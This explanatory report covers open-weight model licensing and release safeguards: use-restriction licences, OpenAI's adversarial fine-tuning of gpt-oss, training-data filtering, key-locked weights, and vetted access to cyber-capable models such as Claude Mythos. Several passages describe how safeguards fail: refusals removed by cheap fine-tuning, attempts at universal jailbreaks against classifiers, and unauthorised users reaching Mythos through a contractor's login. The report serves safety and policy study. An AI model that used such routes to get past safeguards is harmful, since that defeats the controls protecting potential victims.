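The 0.5% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The formula also assumes that recipients act independently. If leaks cluster, for example because several people join the same protest, the chance of at least one is lower. But an approved university includes many people, any of whom might copy the file, and someone could steal it from a recipient who never meant to share it.

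### BLOOM's list of forbidden uses

BigScience wanted people from many language communities to be able to examine BLOOM, regardless of where they lived or whether they belonged to an institution. An application process like Meta's would have excluded many of them. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the project first considered a non-commercial licence but dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. For example, trolls may earn nothing from abuse, and many businesses do nothing harmful.

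The project instead wrote a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) had proposed such licences as a way to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable. A standard open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose. A RAIL gives similar freedom to copy and change a model but prohibits a list of uses.

The licence from BigScience (2022) lists 13 forbidden uses. Users may not harass or defame people, impersonate them, or spread verifiably false information to harm them. They may not publish machine-written text without saying that a machine wrote it. They also may not use the model to give medical advice or to predict whether somebody will commit a crime.

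Anyone who passes BLOOM on, modifies it or offers it as an online service must include these restrictions in their own agreement with users. The licence also covers new models trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. Anyone who breaks the restrictions is using the model without permission, so the licensor could in principle sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement.

If GPT-J had come with this licence, Kilcher's undisclosed bots would have violated the licence, and he would have had to attach the same bans to GPT-4chan. But the licence would not have stopped him from downloading or fine-tuning GPT-J. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it had no way to disable a copy that someone had downloaded.

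The bans also affected legitimate work. When BigScience invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that the rule on labelling machine-written text affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking sentences. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduced a version of the licence for other models, the RAIL Initiative advises people whose harmless use is forbidden to ask the licensor for an exception, so honest researchers may still have to apply for permission.

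### Who can sue, and whom

The RAIL Initiative let whoever releases a model decide whether to enforce the licence. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) found that the general version requires people to pass on the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" but does not say who could enforce them. Mitchell imagines that BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass somebody online. The licence does not make clear whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company would have to. By default, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and only the owner of a copyright can sue for infringement.

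Meta's LLaMA licence was clearer but no better for victims, because it expressly gave third parties no rights. BLOOM's licence named "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, and that collaboration was winding down by late June 2022.

A larger doubt is whether anybody owns the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are probably not subject to copyright, because a court could regard them as purely functional. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on the contract, which binds only people who agreed to it, and people who got LLaMA through 4chan had not. Meta's takedown requests relied on the same uncertain copyright claim, though at least one worked without a court ruling on it.

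As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms, although some had suspended users' accounts on hosted services. They describe Stable Diffusion as a perfect test case. Its licence forbids harassment, and people had used the model to make sexual images of others without consent, but no private lawsuit followed. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that used open models in this way, under California's business law. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, May 2025) still described use restrictions as untested in court.

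Breaches are also hard to discover. McDuff and colleagues note that software can search public code for a model with a particular licence, but may not be able to detect how people use it. A large company might have staff to investigate, but a university group that publishes a model will often never learn of the misuse.

### What the terms may still deter

Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter surprisingly well, at least among people who read the terms and whom a court could identify and hold to account. A company that sells surveillance software has lawyers and assets, and its customers may ask what its product is built on, so it has a reason to avoid a model whose licence forbids surveillance. A licence without restrictions would give it what Mitchell calls "legal comfort". The RAIL Initiative similarly argues that restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them,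 because the licensor always could. It admits, though, that their mere presence may not be enough.

Published terms can also establish a norm. An employee who objects to a project, or a host deciding whether to remove a model, can point to a rule the developer wrote in advance. Lawmakers have used licences too. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires developers that license certain AI systems to bind licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

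Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse any of this prevents, and it is least likely to affect an anonymous abuser with no money. Henderson and Lemley also worry that broad terms discourage good-faith research and let companies restrict competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are forbidden, because that would give the rules a firmer basis and more democratic legitimacy. But much hateful speech is lawful in the United States, so a statute there might never forbid some uses that BLOOM's licence forbids.

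### Exclusions by company size and place

After LLaMA, Meta's licences excluded some users for reasons that had little to do with misuse. Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release needed separate permission from Meta (Fortune, 2023). The clause could affect only the largest technology companies, some of them Meta's direct competitors. The licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, has a similar rule.

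In 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, from the European Union. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes Meta's complaint about the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) from Meta denies individuals domiciled in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, the rights to the multimodal models.

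The exclusion does not apply to end users. Meta explains on its developer website that a company based elsewhere may build a product on these models and sell it in the EU. People in Berlin can therefore use an American product that contains the model, although a start-up there cannot build one. The rule seems mainly to limit Meta's own legal risk, since it does not protect Europeans from anything the model might do.

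| | LLaMA (2023) | BLOOM (2022) | Llama 4 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may have the weights | Researchers whom Meta approves | Anyone | Most people, but the largest companies need permission and the EU exclusion covers multimodal models |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Military use | Forbidden | Not on the list | Forbidden |
| Harassment | Forbidden only if it breaks the law or violates rights | Forbidden | Forbidden |
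| Machine-written text | No rule on disclosure | Users must disclose it | Users may not present it as human |

Many supporters of open-source software object to such terms because open source traditionally means that anyone may use the software for any purpose. In the Open Source Initiative's forum discussion *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one contributor cited the exclusion of Europeans as a reason to stop calling Llama 4 open source. Llama 4 does not meet the traditional definition, but neither does BLOOM, because its licence bans use for harassment.

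### Use restrictions in 2025 and 2026

McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had one with use restrictions and 61.5% had a standard open-source licence. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the share of licences with use restrictions grew from almost nothing in mid-2022 to more than 20% within 18 months. That share may have fallen since, though the two studies may have counted differently.

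Some major developers have dropped the restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows any use. Stability AI switched Stable Diffusion from a restricted licence to an open-source one and then back. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. PyTorch, a widely used project for building AI models, has promoted OpenMDW, a standard model licence with no use restrictions, and argues that the existing mix of licences creates legal uncertainty for developers and users.

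In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as Slashdot reported in *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*. Earlier Gemma models had a custom licence that forbade harassment and the promotion of hatred. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so using Gemma 4 to harass people does not breach its licence, though it may be illegal.

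## Open-weight models of 2025 and 2026: testing or removing a capability before release

If an open-weight model cannot do something dangerous, it matters much less who downloads it and what its licence forbids. Developers can test how dangerous an abuser could make a model and publish it only if the result is reassuring. They can also try to keep the dangerous ability out of the weights. A newer, still experimental method leaves the ability in the weights but locks it.

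### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers of such models had usually tested how often the finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined abuser would fine-tune the model first, so these tests examine the wrong version. Their team at OpenAI therefore trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and others to be as good as possible at harmful biology or at hacking. It kept all these versions private.

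The team imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They easily reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The team compared its results with what an abuser could already get from other models. It tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested o3, a closed OpenAI model, as a rough upper limit on what an abuser could extract from a hosted model by tricking it. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

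OpenAI's safety framework has a danger threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so a model that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too. But OpenAI had just treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology, so leading models were no longer clearly below the threshold.

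The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Training the model to hack made little difference. The version trained to hack did slightly better than the original on professional-level competition puzzles, but the difference could have been chance, and no version beat o3. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model failed unless it had hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early, rather than from the security problems themselves.

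According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase what abusers could do in biology.

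This was a much better test than counting refusals, but it could have erred in either direction. The team did not retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what abusers could already do with them. But its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not give the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a patient attacker might get further, especially with methods invented after 2025.

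Such tests also become less reassuring as models improve. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new ways to release models safely.

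### Filtering the training data

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, which is why fine-tuning can undo it easily. In filtering, the developer searches the training text for dangerous material and deletes it before training begins, so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a model stays ignorant of dangerous knowledge that was removed from its training data. Some of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, the group that had published GPT-J, and others at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from all the text, while for the others the team removed material on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team used published science, such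 as research on how flu viruses mutate to spread through the air, as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

The filter has two stages. A program first checks every document against a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the sensitive subjects. More than 90% of the documents pass this check and stay in the training data. A small language model then estimates how likely each of the others is to contain the unwanted knowledge, so that the developer can keep a harmless biology text that mentions pathogens. The strictest version skips the second stage and deletes every document the list flags, about 8% of those in the main training phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

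The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On subjects other than biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

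The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subjects. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Developers had added earlier protections after the main training, and attackers had consistently undone those within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text broke one of those earlier protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

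In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. The collection they used belongs to a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble. The models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

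Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, because they could still understand a text. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this and worked well in combination with filtering. But no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

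This weakness matters less when the documents are easy to find, since an abuser could read them without a model's help. The provider of a hosted model could even benefit from this weakness by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and connecting the model to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users.

Filtering out only part of the text on a subject may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text in the training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found no clear difference in biology ability. The remaining half may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from.

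### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking. British and American government testers had examined its previous model, Kimi K3, in July, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on the same set of tests. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

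As Moonshot trained K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro, the model became steadily better at exploiting flaws, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that some of the ability came from security material in the general training data and some from security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

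Moonshot then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run any code the model supplied. Constantin (2026) reported Moonshot's figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

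| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The weights became public on 4 November. The cut had doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the version trained without the cut scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the cut removed only a sixth of that gain. Given ten such flaws, an attacker could expect to exploit about eight with the released model, instead of nine with the uncut version.

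Moonshot aimed to keep the release from extending what freely available models could do, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. By its own figures it succeeded, since the uncut model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released model did not. It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This approach judges a release by its marginal risk, so the limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model.

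Although K3.1 Pro stayed behind the leading models, it was still a very capable hacking tool. In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of them it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model from June. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model could complete the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

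In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and it thinks this gap has broadly held. So there is no sign that Moonshot's cut made the public wait noticeably longer to download a model with the hacking ability that Anthropic was restricting access to.

Hacking is probably a bad candidate for removal, because finding a flaw in a program mostly takes skills that any good programmer has. Someone who needs a particular fact about a virus, by contrast, must find it somewhere. The gpt-oss test supports this view of hacking. If most of a model's failures at hacking come from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, general improvements will also make it a better hacker.

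Moonshot also removed material only from the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything from the start. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on security tasks again. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, so it doesn't show how quickly such training would restore the lost points.

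Moonshot argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier calls this a serious argument. Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and because AI tools are not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust in the most exposed systems. If Moonshot is right, its cut to the model's capabilities also harms defenders, because they download the same weakened model.

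The cut was still worth publishing because developers rarely measure the same model with and without a dangerous part of its training. Maier suggests that others could report the same comparison.

### Abilities locked behind a key

Filtering takes an ability away from legitimate users too. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to keep it for some people. The developer publishes a single set of weights, which works as an ordinary model for the public and reveals extra abilities to anyone with a secret key.

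Earlier researchers had trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Attackers could get around this by fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples of the locked behaviour. In the new design, called a tiered language model, the key is instead a list of swaps, each exchanging a group of weights in one part of the model with a group in another. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values. Someone with the list can rearrange the downloaded file and run what is in effect a different model.

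Rearranging the weights of a finished model would simply break it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. In the first stage both learn from the same public text, but only the keyed arrangement adjusts the movable weights. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. In the second stage the developer freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on the restricted material, using the keyed arrangement. This training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

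loss = error on the restricted material with the key + β × change in behaviour without the key

A larger β keeps the public version closer to how it behaved before the second stage.

El Feghali and colleagues tested the idea with harmless abilities. They taught a 650-million-parameter model Spanish as a restricted skill. With the key, its Spanish steadily improved and it kept its English. Without the key, it made no progress in Spanish. They also restricted instruction-following. On a standard test in which an AI judge compares answers, the keyed version's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public version's fell to about 15%. A 180-million-parameter model memorised the details of 400 invented people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

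The second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the computation needed for the main training, and the key for the larger model takes up about 13 kilobytes.

El Feghali and colleagues tried three ways to recover the 400 biographies without the full key. Fine-tuning the public version on half of them revealed nothing about the other half. A partial key was almost useless unless it contained more than 90% of the full key. The movable weights left a statistical trace that helped to identify them but did not show how to rearrange them.

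These results come from two tiny models, and Kimi K3 has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the larger one. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security and acknowledge that an attacker with a lot of computing power could search for the swaps in cleverer ways.

The biography experiment also points to a limit that larger models would not remove. The lock stopped the attacker from recovering what was hidden, but the public version learned the half of the secret it was given about as fast as a model that had never contained any of it. The lock can therefore protect only knowledge that attackers do not have and cannot collect for themselves.

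Using a key also means that somebody must again decide which users get access. A 13-kilobyte key is far easier to leak than LLaMA's weights were, and after a leak the developer cannot make copies that people have already downloaded require a different key.

### Why these methods do not suit hate speech

Filtering has worked much less well on abuse than on biology. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from their training data. Both found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on one team's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better, and a few examples in the prompt could still draw out harmful behaviour.

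O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in what the model has to know. Scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small share of the training text, so a model that never saw them can't easily work them out. Abuse doesn't require such precise knowledge, so a model that writes fluently and knows the names of different groups of people already has most of what it needs. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the ToxiGen project, in which GPT-3 wrote convincing hate speech after being given only a few example sentences.

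Restoring a model's ability to write insults would also be cheap. GPT-4chan was only a fine-tuned copy of a public model, and its training posts were free to download. O'Brien and colleagues rely on the high cost of good training text to slow down a would-be bioterrorist, but the text needed to train a model to write insults is not expensive.

Removing toxic text may also make a model less useful against hate speech. The other two teams suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Meta's OPT-175B, for example, was better than GPT-3 at recognising abuse and more likely to produce it.

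Testing would not help much either. A developer could train its model to be as hateful as possible, as OpenAI did with biology, but this would almost certainly work on any fluent model, so the test would not separate models that are safe to publish from those that are not. A secret key would also fail, because a troll could fine-tune the public version on forum posts without the key.

The remaining controls are outside the weights. A host can refuse to distribute a model that someone has trained for abuse, and a website can make it hard for bots to post, for example by requiring a login.

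### The case for keeping the most capable models closed

If a developer cannot show through tests that a very capable model is safe, and cannot remove the dangerous ability, it can still withhold the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes this a general rule. It divides AI systems into learning, exploration and frontier tiers. Learning models would be deliberately limited and open to everyone. Exploration models could be downloadable, under conditions that become stricter with capability. Frontier models would never be publicly downloadable, and only vetted organisations could use them.

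An independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales and assign it to the highest tier that any of them indicates:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, danger of the field of use, purpose and safety record)

A developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational, because the capability rating would override the stated purpose.

The main argument is that a safety test before release covers only the developer's original model. Users then make many other models from it, and nobody has to test those. In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 using less than $200 worth of computing.

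This objection is strong against tests that only count refusals, but weaker against the gpt-oss test, because OpenAI built and tested the most dangerous versions it could. The case for keeping weights closed then depends on whether attackers will eventually make the model much more dangerous than the developer did. That is hard to predict, and the developer cannot take the weights back if it guesses wrong.

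The proposal also acknowledges the benefits of openness, which include privacy, easier research, models adapted to languages that large companies neglect, and less dependence on a few providers. The two lower tiers would preserve many of these benefits, but only for models less capable than the best. Closing the top tier would also concentrate the most powerful systems in fewer hands, a drawback the proposal accepts.

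Nobody has a good estimate of the size of the benefits of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what these models contribute to the economy and relied on figures from related fields. One study projected that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures show that open tools are popular and probably valuable, but they are weak evidence of what people would lose if only the weights of the most capable models stayed private.

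Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish even a very capable model if the developer had credible evidence that it could manage the risks. This is more permissive than a fixed rule for the top tier, but it relies heavily on tests that are becoming harder to interpret. They also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

Either approach would need someone to enforce it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably belong in the frontier tier, yet Moonshot was free to publish it. Under the tiered proposal, national AI safety institutes and an international standards body would handle enforcement. The proposal acknowledges that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless of the rules. According to the proposal, tiers would make uncontrolled releases of the most capable models rarer and more costly but would not end them.

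## Claude Mythos and Trusted Access for Cyber: choosing and vetting users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it did not plan to sell to the public. Customers could use it only through hosted services and by invitation. Because the weights stayed private, Anthropic could refuse applicants, monitor users and cut off their access, but it still had to decide whom to trust.

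### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at hacking (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In a few weeks, the company used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

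Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, so it could not easily have removed them without making the model a worse programmer. Instead, it restricted who could use the model. The project began with twelve organisations: Anthropic itself; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use. It told open-source maintainers how to apply but offered other organisations no application process.

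On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest to stating a selection rule when it says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

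The rule makes sense when few applicants can have access, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But an applicant isn't necessarily trustworthy because an attack on it would do great damage, so Anthropic also made each new partner meet security requirements first. The rule also favours large suppliers. A firm that makes booking software for a few hundred clinics would never qualify, though its customers need protection too.

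Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Five months later Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. In some of the British tests, it roughly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

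There was one good argument for expanding access slowly. The first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and people could not check, report and repair them as fast as the model found them.

### Users without an invitation

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview without an invitation on the day it was announced, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

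Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's access and guessed where the model was located from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

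Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That statement did not confirm the access, and the other news reports mostly repeat Bloomberg's, so they add little independent support. But Bloomberg saw documents and spoke to a source, so unapproved people probably did use the model. None of these reports suggests that they copied the weights, so Anthropic could still block their access.

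Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported that a Discord group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Stricter customer vetting would not have kept the group out, because it never applied for access. A company that restricts a model also has to vet its contractors and limit what each contractor's login can reach.

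### One model with two names

In early June Anthropic said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for the public release of a model as capable as Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Within a week it released such a model to the public as Claude Fable 5, saying its safeguards were now strong enough. It gave Project Glasswing's members the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. Both cost the same, so customers needed permission to use Mythos 5 but did not have to pay more for it.

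Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They look for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share was probably much higher for security specialists, because the reported figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about hacking.

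The classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such tricks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice an attacker before the damage spreads.

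This split let the public use a very capable model for most purposes, and Anthropic had to vet only the people who wanted it for the remaining uses. The US government made Anthropic withdraw both models in June, but the arrangement later resumed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the same division in late November between Fable 5.2, for everyone, and Mythos 5.2, for vetted users.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

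OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said access should depend on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and that it wanted to automate more of these decisions over time.

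OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer refusals that could examine a finished program for flaws without its source code. The company initially gave it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. US government agencies did not get it at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

OpenAI therefore still had to choose among applicants. Its rules in late November 2026 list several approval factors, including the applicant's ability to strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which two reviewers could easily assess differently. An identity check is more objective, but it establishes only who an applicant is, so someone still has to judge whether that person should get help with writing exploits.

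By June the programme had three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5 model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on systems to test their security. In August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity.

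OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login check or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

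Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test, because it removed the filters around the model but left the model's trained refusals in place. The test covered only the riskiest kinds of request, so Blue may still help a lot with routine defence. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, which did not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

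Buying a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval. Approved users may not resell their access, pass it to customers or build it into a product. Otherwise, one vetted company could give access to any number of people OpenAI had never checked. Users may also test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. This rule is harder to enforce because scanning one's own network can look much like scanning someone else's.

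Individuals need a paid account and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is the one logging in. The identity check alone would not stop a criminal who cannot pass vetting from using the stolen password of someone who has, but with this requirement the criminal would also need that person's key.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened its own application process, the Cyber Verification Program, in April 2026. At first it had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on the rules on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page as of early December.

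| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
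| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| US government review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Of every applicant, with Anthropic |

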